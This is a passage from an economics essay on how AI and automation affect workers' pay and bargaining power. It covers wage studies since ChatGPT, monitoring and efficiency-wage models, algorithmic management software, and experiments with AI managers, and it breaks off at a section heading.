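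Because these are correlations, Autor and Thompson also used the 1977 descriptions to predict how each occupation's expertise would change if computers took over all its routine tasks. Relative pay later rose in the occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it. Pay need not fall outright when an occupation loses expert tasks, because the remaining workers also produce more. In lecture slides from MIT (2026), pay in an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks stays flat or falls if those are the expert tasks, and rises if they are the simple ones.

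The main weakness of this evidence about workers' leverage is that average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise. If the half-million accounting jobs that disappeared were the worst paid, the average would have risen anyway. Autor and Thompson suspect that both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed changed, but they can't confidently separate the two with their data. They also acknowledge that employment may have fallen simply because firms needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

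In the test based on routine tasks, the employment result is clear only when four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators, are excluded. The model fits these four badly because it assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Someone worried about AI would want to understand these cases most.

### When one task holds up the rest

Under the assumption that output is zero unless a worker does every remaining task, automating all but one task can increase the output lost if the worker quits. Suppose a loan officer spends nine hours preparing each file and one hour approving it. If AI prepares the files, the officer can approve ten in the time that one used to take, so ten loans stall instead of one if the officer quits.

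The strength of that bargaining position depends on how many other people can approve loans. If the bank had ten officers and the number of loans doesn't grow, it now needs only one of them, and the other nine can do the remaining hour of work just as well. No individual officer is essential even though the task is, so competition among the ten could push pay down. The officer who stays can claim a large part of the gain only if approval takes a license or judgment that few people have. A strike also depends on how many people can do the task, because all of them would have to stop work together.

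The advantage may also be temporary. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay in an occupation keeps rising as machines take over its easier tasks. When they take the last expert task, pay drops at once to what anyone could earn in unskilled work. A raise therefore doesn't mean that a job is safe. The loan officer would want to negotiate job security while approval still requires a person, but a bank that expects AI to approve loans next year has little reason to agree.

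### Higher wages with a smaller labor share

So far, the harm to workers has come from losing rents or scarce skills. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation can raise average wages even as it reduces labor's share of income. The average wage equals labor's share times output per hour, so higher output per hour can more than offset a smaller share, as it did in the baseline job when output rose from 100 to 120.

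Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling labor and capital doubles output, the labor share (the share of income that goes to workers) that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. When the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage. They estimate that this is the case in all 12 rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share goes with a wage increase of about 2.4 percent, and the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other 11 countries, the labor share rose slightly from the mid-1990s, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

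The result depends on the assumption of competitive markets, in which workers earn no rents and bargaining power plays no part. Autor and Kausik accept that wages should fall if firms cut the labor share by using market power or taking rents from workers. They differ on this point from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who find that the automated jobs did pay rents and that automation added almost nothing to the average wage after 1980. The US regression uses the observed labor share, so it can't distinguish a decline caused by machines from one caused by weaker unions. If weaker unions caused much of the decline, the 16 percent figure counts a financial loss to workers as a gain.

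Average pay can also rise while many workers lose. Autor and Kausik note that a falling labor share may increase inequality and reduce pay in some sectors, and that it widens income gaps because few people own much capital.

### Technology or weaker institutions

Economists who blame institutions for workers' loss of power start from the same shrinking rents, the extra pay some workers receive compared with similar workers elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers added up these rents for union members, employees of large firms and workers in high-paying industries. The total fell from 12 percent of the income US nonfinancial corporations generated in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s. The drop is large enough to explain the whole fall in labor's share of income at those companies. The extra pay at large firms has shrunk by about a third since the 1980s.

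Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance*, list competition from technology and low-wage countries among the causes of the decline in worker power, but they offer two pieces of evidence against technology as the main cause. Labor's share of income fell much more in the United States than in other rich countries, which had access to similar technology. And from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, union membership fell by almost the same proportion in US sectors that differed greatly in their exposure to technology, trade and deregulation.

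Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that technology by itself has little effect on who gets the gains from growth, and that employers who already have too much power use technology to claim more of those gains. Their report was written for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors stronger unions. The institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn’t AI, it’s unbalanced employer power* summarizes their evidence. Productivity growth, which should speed up if machines are replacing people faster, slowed during the decades they study. When it did speed up, unemployment was lower and wages grew faster for more workers.

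Slow productivity growth is not strong evidence that automation has done little harm to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised US productivity by only 0.3 to 1.3 percent over 36 years, yet caused about half the rise in inequality between groups. If they are right, automation can do a lot of damage to wages while barely raising productivity, because lost rents cancel most of the savings. The record of earlier technologies is also an uncertain guide to AI, which can do different tasks.

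Comparisons between countries are more persuasive. If similar machines were available everywhere and the labor share fell mainly in the United States, something specific to the United States must explain the difference. But the comparison can't show how much of the American decline would have happened without the machines, because weak institutions could have made the same technology more harmful.

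The best evidence for technology's effect on wages comes from comparing 500 groups of workers within the United States, where national laws and politics were the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that exposure to automation explains 53 percent of the differences in wage growth among these groups, after allowing for education, gender and shifts between industries. Their main regressions do not control for the loss of union coverage, which may have hit many of the same groups. A fall in union pay could also cause larger wage losses near the top of a group's pay range, where union jobs would tend to be.

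The evidence on job changes is harder to explain by weaker unions alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo tracked workers' moves while holding the rent in each type of job constant, so their estimate doesn't include losses from high-rent jobs becoming worse. They find that automation explains between a third and two-thirds of the differences in how far groups of workers moved away from high-rent jobs. Stansbury and Summers, by contrast, find that rents shrank mainly within industries, as one would expect if unions weakened and managers grew tougher.

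The two accounts may therefore describe different losses, since some workers lost well-paid jobs while others kept jobs that no longer paid as well. These losses overlap, because a car plant that replaces its welders with robots also reduces the average rent in its industry. Separating them would take data that follow individual workers and record which machines their employers bought and whether a union represented them.

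AI could provide a better test, because few people in finance and professional services belong to a union and AI can do much of the work there. If pay premiums shrink in those fields as AI spreads, falling union membership can't be the main reason, although tougher management still could be.

The accounts are also compatible because institutions create many of the rents that automation removes. A worker whose union has already lost its power may earn $20 an hour, which includes no rent, so a machine that costs $24 an hour is not worth buying. If a union wins $27 but leaves decisions about machinery to the employer, the machine becomes worth buying. A union that could bargain over both wages and machinery could instead accept $22 in return for a promise to keep the job, and the worker and the employer would each be $2 an hour better off than if the employer had bought the machine. Whether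 higher wages speed up automation in general is a separate empirical question.

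## What wage and job-mobility data show since ChatGPT

Most of the evidence so far comes from machines and software that employers bought before 2020. For generative AI, economists can use November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, as a starting date. If the technology has already moved power toward employers, pay since then should have grown more slowly in occupations where AI can do more of the work, and workers in those occupations should have had more trouble moving to better jobs. The most detailed US study finds both, but a Danish study that identifies which workers use AI finds no effect on their pay.

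### Pay and job moves in exposed occupations

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, rank US occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model can do or speed up. The score is based on each job's tasks before ChatGPT, so later changes in pay can't influence it. They compare how pay changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, and report each result as the difference between an occupation near the bottom of the ranking (the 10th percentile) and one near the top (the 90th). The study covers industries made up largely of office work, including finance, information and professional services.

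For the pay of all workers, they used official survey data on 431 occupations. Before 2022, pay in more and less exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. By 2025, median hourly pay after inflation had fallen 4.9 percent in a highly exposed occupation relative to a little-exposed one. They detected no fall in employment but could not rule one out. The same comparison gives a central estimate of a fall in employment of about 11 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a gain of about a tenth.

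The data on starting pay and job changes come from Revelio, a database of online résumés and professional profiles. They allow a comparison of more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and year, which excludes changes that affect all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a bank holding down every starting salary because interest rates are high. On this measure, starting pay in new positions was about 4 percent lower for more exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024, 8 percent lower in 2025 and 10.8 percent lower by mid-2026. Revelio estimates many of these salaries from a mix of sources, but pay in job advertisements, which needs no estimating, was also lower, by 8.7 percent. Differences in the education, experience and demographics of new hires explain little of the gap.

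Junior positions lost the most, with a gap of 7.5 percent by 2026, compared with 3.2 percent for mid-level positions. The estimate for senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Rank mattered more than age, since junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties. The gap was more than twice as large at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

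The share of workers leaving their employer in a year also fell by 3.0 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in little-exposed ones. Moves to another job within 90 days fell 29 percent from their usual rate, which accounts for 2.8 of those points. Exits into longer spells without work barely changed. The fall in pay would normally make people leave faster. That they left more slowly suggests that other employers were offering less, which is a fall in b in the wage formula. This is more likely than workers having become more content with their jobs.

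The timing of the drop in job moves fits AI less well. Most of the drop had happened by 2024, and more than half by 2023, when few employers could have handed much work to a chatbot. Starting pay kept falling as AI systems improved, which is closer to what one would expect if AI were the cause.

### From departures to a wage markdown

Fewer job moves suggest weaker outside options, but they don't establish that employers gained power over pay. To test whether they did, Azar and colleagues estimate the separation elasticity. Using 34 million observations, they relate whether a worker leaves in a given year to the wage the employer advertises for that kind of job.

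A firm that is losing staff may raise its advertised pay, which would make higher pay look ineffective at keeping people. To avoid this problem, the estimate uses only the part of the wage that reflects how generous the firm is in general, based on its pay in other occupations. For example, a bank's pay for lawyers helps predict what it offers analysts, but shouldn't change because analysts are quitting. The average elasticity is −2.27, so a wage 1 percent higher goes with about 2.3 percent fewer departures.

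Converting the elasticity into a markdown starts with doubling it, because higher pay attracts recruits as well as keeping staff, and the standard assumption is that both responses are equally strong. For the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity before ChatGPT was 5.16 (leaving out the minus sign), so a 1 percent higher wage would eventually enlarge the workforce by 10.3 percent. An employer that sets wages to maximize profit pays less than the revenue the last worker adds. The gap, as a share of the wage, is 1 divided by 10.3, or about 10 percent. This means the last worker adds $1.10 of revenue for each dollar of pay, a markdown ratio of 1.10. After ChatGPT the elasticity fell to 2.95, which raises the ratio to 1.17.

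| Exposure of workers' occupations | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Markdown ratio before | Markdown ratio after | Pay cut if output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 1.87 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.37 | 7.5% |
| Middle fifth | 2.29 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 9.6% |
| Most exposed fifth | 5.16 | 2.95 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 6.2% |

The gap between revenue and pay widened by 7 cents per dollar of pay for the most exposed fifth and 10 cents for the least exposed. Azar and colleagues stress the percentage increases, which were 75 and 38 percent, but the most exposed fifth started with a much smaller gap. The last column of the table is calculated from their ratios. If workers' output had stayed the same, the wider markdown would have cut pay by slightly less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The markdowns therefore can't explain why pay in exposed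 occupations fell behind. Either employers' demand for that work weakened, or the conversion from departures to markdowns is unreliable.

The elasticity also fell in the least exposed occupations, where AI should have had the least effect. Part of the change probably reflects a cooler job market, since workers respond less to pay when jobs are scarce and the post-pandemic hiring boom ended around the time ChatGPT arrived.

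Azar and colleagues describe the markdowns as an illustration, since the formula assumes that employers set pay without bargaining. They also accept that lower demand for exposed tasks, choosier employers, or difficulty in moving to less exposed work could each produce the same pattern without any separate rise in monopsony power. An employer's option to automate could also produce it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) suggest in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* that AI may instead lower the expertise an occupation requires, so more people can compete for the same jobs. That would lower pay without cutting employment, much as software did for inventory clerks. But it should also make it easier for newcomers to enter, and the evidence on young workers below suggests the opposite.

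The size of the pay gap is uncertain. In the official data, the average fall since 2022 is 4.6 percent with the study's preferred weights, which are meant to make more and less exposed occupations comparable. It is 1.3 percent without them and about 7 percent with another weighting method. All three estimates show a fall, and controlling for remote work makes little difference.

Exposure measures also don't show whether a firm has adopted AI. A law firm that has never bought an AI tool counts the same as one that uses it every day, if their staff do the same jobs. As a rough check on adoption, Azar and colleagues looked at whether workers listed AI skills on their profiles. Starting pay fell more than twice as much in groups of jobs where at least one worker did. Workers who listed these skills started on 8 to 9 percent more than comparable colleagues, so the people best able to use AI may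 be gaining bargaining power while the groups they belong to lose it.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to measure chatbot adoption directly, surveying people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They linked about 25,000 responses from late 2024 to government records of monthly pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation.

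Chatbot users earned more than nonusers, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged use and 4 percent where it didn't, but the gaps were just as large before ChatGPT's release. After the release, users' earnings, hours and hourly wages changed about as much as those of nonusers, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Earnings rose no more for daily users than for occasional ones, and no more for people who reported saving over an hour a day than for those who saved little. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or change how many young people they employed. In the survey, 97.7 percent of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

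These results offer some reassurance that AI hasn't cut pay, but less that workers are sharing in the gains. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work. If so, output (y) rose. But with β near 0.1, a 10 percent rise in output would lift the baseline wage only from 55 to 56, a raise of less than 2 percent that the study could easily miss. One would therefore expect the null result if AI made people noticeably more productive and employers kept most of the gain, but also if workers overestimated the time they saved. The study can't distinguish these explanations because its data on company revenue stop in 2022.

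The one outcome that did change was occupational mobility, which suggests better outside options. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since 2022, especially IT support, which requires no formal credentials. Those who moved typically went into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people who change occupation often get a raise anyway, and this comparison doesn't show what similar movers earned without AI. There were also too few movers to raise average earnings.

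Other studies find that pay rose in exposed occupations. *Assessing Early Labor Market Effects of Generative AI* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2024) used data on all wage earners in Finland and found that pay rose more in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT, with no significant change in employment. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, puts the gain at €78 a month. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) also reports rising earnings in exposed occupations. Like Azar and colleagues, both teams compared occupations before and after ChatGPT, so the difference between measuring exposure and measuring adoption doesn't fully explain the conflicting results.

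Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, find a small positive link between pay and exposure, which they measure by how often people ask the chatbot Claude for help with an occupation's tasks. This is weaker evidence because it compares pay levels at one time, and highly exposed occupations already had high pay before AI. More usefully, they find that pay is lower where people hand whole tasks to the chatbot and higher where they use it to check or improve their own work.

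### Companies that replaced freelancers

Freelancers hired through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr have almost no job protection. A company can replace one with AI by not posting the next job, with no layoff, severance or union involved. If companies are automating work anywhere, it should show up early among these freelancers.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, examined the bills of thousands of businesses that use Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to freelance websites fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, and the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later.

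To connect the two trends, Stevens compared businesses by how heavily they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. Businesses that had spent at least three-quarters of their budget on freelancers cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant businesses did, and raised the share they spent on AI by 0.8 points more. Stevens calculates that they spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar less on freelancers, though dividing the second change by the first gives about 5 cents. Stevens's figure for the next most reliant group is 30 cents.

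The evidence that these businesses stopped buying freelance work is stronger than the evidence that AI replaced it. A company that spends 75% of its budget on freelancers in one quarter will probably spend a smaller share later, with or without AI, and the most reliant group's spending was already unusually high in late 2021. The records also leave out the pay of any staff who now do the work with AI. But if the true cost is near 30 cents on the dollar, few freelancers could cut their rates enough to compete, and the work would disappear before the threat of automation could lower their pay much.

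### Young workers and the rival explanations

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks millions of US workers through the records of ADP, a payroll company. In its August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. About half of it comes from an 11 percent decline in the exposed occupations, and the rest from 10 percent growth in the others. Experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

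The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but held steady or grew where they use it as a helper. Base pay barely changed. A graduate who can't get a first job has a low b and also misses the experience that would raise it later. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, where the ADP study was also done, cites other US and British research that found similar declines in the hiring of young workers.

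Critics blame other causes, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, argue that the timing doesn't fit AI. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the occupations most exposed to AI are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

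They conceded part of the point about timing. Once they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the decline for young workers became significant only in 2024, so other forces probably caused some of the earlier drop. In their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call the findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

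Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation, because the jobs AI can help with are mostly jobs people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. Remote work could make employers less willing to hire beginners, because people are harder to supervise and teach when they aren't in the office.

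Researchers used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to test whether AI exposure or suitability for remote work better explains the decline in junior hiring. Considered separately, each factor predicts that the junior share of new hires fell about 5 percentage points further by 2025 in highly exposed occupations. When the researchers included both, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

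This weakens the case that AI caused the fall in junior hiring, but it has less bearing on pay. Azar and colleagues control for remote work, and removing that control hardly changes their estimate for starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that their gap remains after controlling for remote work, though they measure how many young people have jobs, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. The Danish data support the skeptics, because early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Employers could still have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and a comparison of adopters with nonadopters would not detect such a freeze.

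### Why the findings on pay disagree

The evidence gives little support to the most obvious explanation, that national institutions such as collective agreements protected Danish pay. If they had, wages should have fallen for workers who negotiate individually relative to those covered by contracts. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference between teachers, whose pay is negotiated centrally, and software developers and marketing staff, who mostly bargain for themselves, though the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Danish institutions also can't explain why base pay barely changed in the ADP data, which cover American workers.

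A difference between new hires and existing staff may explain part of the disagreement. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a loss of bargaining power should appear first in offers to new hires. The Danish study mostly follows people who already had jobs when ChatGPT was released, so it could miss such a loss. The US evidence is mixed. In 2025 the gap was larger for starting pay (about 8 percent) than for the median wage (4.9 percent), but in 2024 it was smaller (about 4 percent against 6.7 percent).

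Lower starting pay also can't account for the whole fall in US median pay. About 15 percent of the workers in the Revelio data leave their employer each year, so roughly 40 percent of jobs would have been refilled after three years. If starting pay in those jobs were 4 to 8 percent lower, average pay would fall by about 2 percent, less than half the 4.9 percent in the official data. Either existing staff also got smaller raises, which is hard to reconcile with the ADP figures, or the 4.9 percent is too high. Lower starting pay could easily account for the 1.3 percent fall estimated without the special weights.

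The studies also differ in whom they compare. Comparing chatbot users with nonusers would miss a loss of bargaining power shared by everyone in an occupation, including workers whose employers haven't adopted AI. The option to automate could cause such a loss, since an employer can threaten to buy software it doesn't yet use. Pay across the exposed Danish occupations should then have fallen behind pay elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard report that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of the country's total earnings and hours, and they take this as a sign that any such spillover is small. This is a weak test, because a 5 percent pay cut in those occupations would lower their share of earnings only from 20 to about 19 percent. None of these comparisons would detect a fall in pay that affected all occupations equally.

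Timing may also explain part of the difference between the Danish and US results. The Danish pay records end in December 2024, before most AI systems that can complete long tasks on their own arrived. The US gap in starting pay was about 4 percent then and has since more than doubled. A delay can't explain everything, since the official US data already showed a 6.7 percent gap in median pay in 2024. Danish records for 2025 and 2026 could show whether pay in exposed occupations fell later in Denmark, particularly for people starting new jobs. If their pay has held up, the cause of the American decline must be something that Denmark doesn't share, or a flaw in the American estimates.

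## Monitoring, algorithmic management and the capture of workers' know-how

An employer that can't see how hard people work may pay them more than it otherwise would, so that they have something to lose if they are caught slacking. This extra pay doesn't depend on unions or scarce skills. AI puts it at risk by making monitoring cheaper. Monitoring can also make it easier for the employer to automate, because a detailed record of how people work can help it build a system that does the same work.

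### Why being hard to observe can be worth money

A night guard who sleeps through half the shift will probably get away with it. If the guard could start another job at the same pay tomorrow, they would lose nothing even if they were caught. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) model a labor market with this problem in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*.

In the model, workers either make an effort, which lowers their utility by e each period, or shirk and produce nothing. The employer catches shirkers at a rate q per period and fires them. Workers also lose jobs for unrelated reasons at a rate s. Unemployed people receive benefits z and find work at a rate a, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. Shirking spares a worker e each period but adds a risk, at rate q, of losing the job, so workers make the effort only if having the job is worth at least e/q more to them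 than being unemployed.

The job beats unemployment by w − e − z each period. That advantage lasts only until the worker loses the job anyway, or would have found another one, and the worker gives less weight to the distant future. Its total value is therefore (w − e − z)/(a + s + r). Requiring this to be at least e/q gives

w ≥ z + e + e(a + s + r)/q.

The first two terms compensate workers for lost benefits and for effort. The third is a rent, which shrinks as q rises. Suppose z = 40, e = 10 and a + s + r = 0.5. If q is 0.25, the employer needs four periods on average to catch a shirker, and the lowest wage that prevents shirking is 40 + 10 + 20 = 70. If new software raises q to 1, that wage falls to 40 + 10 + 5 = 55.

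| Case | a + s + r | q | e | Required wage | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose monitoring | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Close monitoring | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Loose monitoring, jobs hard to find | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Close monitoring, jobs hard to find | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 52.50 | 2.50 |
| Close monitoring, faster pace | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 62.50 | 7.50 |

When jobs are hard to find, fear of unemployment already motivates workers, so closer monitoring saves the employer only 7.50 instead of 15. US hiring is slow now, so employers have less to gain from monitoring in this way than they would in a boom. In the last row, the employer uses closer monitoring to demand 50% more effort and still pays less than it did under loose monitoring.

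Employers pay this rent without negotiation because it is profitable to do so. Even a worker with no bargaining skill and no union can therefore receive it, and can lose it while v and β stay the same.

In the model, cheaper labor can also mean more hiring. If a worker produces 65 a day, an employer will create the job at a wage of 55 but not at 70. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that looser monitoring raises both wages and unemployment, so closer monitoring should lower both. Wages then recover part of the cut, because people who find jobs more easily have less to fear from dismissal. If a + s + r rose to 1, the required wage under close monitoring would be 60.

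Employers may still monitor more than is good for society. Suppose the software costs 12 a day per worker and saves the employer 15 in wages. The employer gains 3 and the worker loses 15, so society is 12 worse off unless the lower wage leads to new jobs. Shapiro and Stiglitz find that when output rises in proportion to employment, firms choose too much monitoring. A tax on monitoring, with the proceeds returned to firms, would then raise welfare, though it would also reduce employment.

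The results of the Austrian benefit reforms don't fit this model well. In the formula, an extra dollar of unemployment benefits (z) raises the required wage by a dollar, but Austrian wages rose by less than a cent. The result held for low-paid workers too, and Shapiro and Stiglitz expected the mechanism to matter most in lower-paid manual jobs. This weakens the defense that the formula only sets a minimum wage for each firm, so that firms already paying more for other reasons won't respond when the minimum rises. The model is a better guide to whether monitoring raises or lowers pay than to how much.

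### What the software does and how common it is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes scanners on a warehouse conveyor belt that checked whether workers were inspecting hundreds of items an hour. In offices and clinics, employers track how long tasks take and read what staff write. College administrators read an adjunct professor's comments on students' personal essays. Call-center software can score the content or tone of every conversation. Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say please and thank you (*Your boss is watching you*, KESQ, 2026).

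These tools raise q only for the things they measure. Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist in Bussewitz's article, adjusted medication for patients with diabetes and heart disease and often worked through interpreters. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Managers can see from such data that a pharmacist is slow, but not whether the extra minutes prevented a mistake.

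The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) has the best figures on how common such software is. It reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 software tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more.

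Those numbers overstate how much AI is involved. The definition covers software that merely collects data on workers, and it counts a program that allocates shifts the same as one that scores phone calls. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. The breakdown by type is more useful for judging bargaining power. In the four European countries, 67 percent of managers reported monitoring tools but only 35 percent tools that evaluate performance. Across all six countries, 14 percent reported tools that punish poor work. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, pay depends on q, the chance that a shirker loses the job, so software that records slow work has little effect on pay if nobody acts on the record.

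US firms are the exception, with adoption near 90 percent for both monitoring and evaluation tools. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and talks between employers and workers may explain lower adoption elsewhere. In every country, cost was the main reason firms gave for not using these tools, and staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States.

More recent accounts describe increasingly intrusive tools. *Bossware Comes To California*, published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labor organizations, names dozens of products. Some collect fingerprints, eye movements or voice characteristics, and some keep tracking people after work (Lansing 2026, *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told Bussewitz that employers tend to try the more intrusive tools on the workers with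 the least power. The data these tools collect can also help an employer spot union organizers.

### How people respond when software judges them

Employers often avoid cutting pay for fear that resentful staff will work less hard. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resent a low rating less when it comes from software. The researchers recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft and paid them to make an iron pickaxe, a task that takes several steps and allows different strategies. A manager's avatar watched each player during three ten-minute rounds. After each round, the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

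The researchers randomly assigned each player a skilled human manager, a human manager who saw an AI system's recommendation, or one of two AI managers. The first AI manager was the same system that made the recommendations, and it followed rules about how quickly a player should progress. The second had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Players rated advanced | Sense of fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
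|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | |
| Human advised by AI | 26 cents | 31% | no clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 1% | no clear difference |
| AI that learned from ratings | 11 cents | 1% | both lower |

The rule-based system paid about 40 percent less than human managers, yet the players working under it felt just as fairly treated. Under a human manager, players rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than players whose ratings matched. Under the rule-based system, that gap was less than half as large. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take less offense at a rating from software because they see no intention behind it. When a human delivered ratings shaped by the same software, players reacted much as they did to other human managers.

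Another explanation is that most players got what they expected. About 61 percent had rated themselves intermediate, and the rule-based system gave 88 percent of players that rating. Human managers were more generous. Of their ratings, 46 percent were advanced, while only 31 percent of players had rated themselves that highly. Players who expected 20 cents and got it had little reason to complain, because they could not know that a human might have paid them 50.

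The finding on motivation is also less solid than the paper's title suggests. The estimated drop was 0.07 under the rule-based system and 0.14 under the harsher one. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but the margins of error overlap, so the study can't establish that only the harsher system demotivated people. Players also worked for only about 40 minutes and could not talk to one another. Warehouse staff who compare pay with colleagues might react differently, and the drop in fairness under the harsher system suggests a limit to what people will accept from software.

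People may also change how they work when an AI judges their output. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 US workers to write captions for 20 photographs. Each received $8 plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its image. The researchers told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would.

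Workers judged by ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229 in the other group) and spent less time on each. They pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, twice the other group's rate, which suggests they used tools like ChatGPT more. Among captions of the same length, theirs scored 12 to 20 percent of a standard deviation lower, whether people or ChatGPT graded them.

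That loss of quality is small, and it depends on what the employer wants. Before any adjustment for length, the student graders gave slightly higher marks to the captions written for ChatGPT, because they liked longer ones. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three students who each graded the full set cost $6,480 in total, or $2,160 each. An employer that could afford to check only a sample of the work can now check all of it, and a small loss of quality is unlikely to deter it.

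### Pay set separately for each worker

Software that records which offers each worker accepts can estimate the lowest pay each will accept. Suppose three couriers will deliver a parcel for no less than $6, $8 and $10 respectively, and each delivery is worth $11 to the platform. If the platform has to pay everyone the same, it earns the most by offering $8. Two couriers accept and it earns $6, whereas it would earn $5 by offering $6 and $3 by offering $10. If it can make separate offers, it pays $6, $8 and $10, all three couriers work, and it earns $9.

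The courier who would have worked for $6 loses a rent of $2, while the one who holds out for $10 gets work but ends up no better off than staying home. As with closer monitoring, the employer hires more people and keeps more of the surplus. A posted pay scale prevents this, because the employer has to pay everyone the rate needed to attract the last worker.

Field evidence comes mostly from platforms. Dong and colleagues cite studies of ride-hailing and delivery in which workers managed by AI drove longer hours for lower earnings. Personalized offers could cause that, but so could a platform signing up more drivers for the same number of trips. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing the offers that different drivers received for the same trip at the same moment, and each driver sees only their own. Outside platforms, software that directly affects pay is less common. In the OECD survey,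 23 percent of managers across the six countries reported tools that reward good performance, but the reward may be a bonus or only a place on a leaderboard.

### What workers might gain

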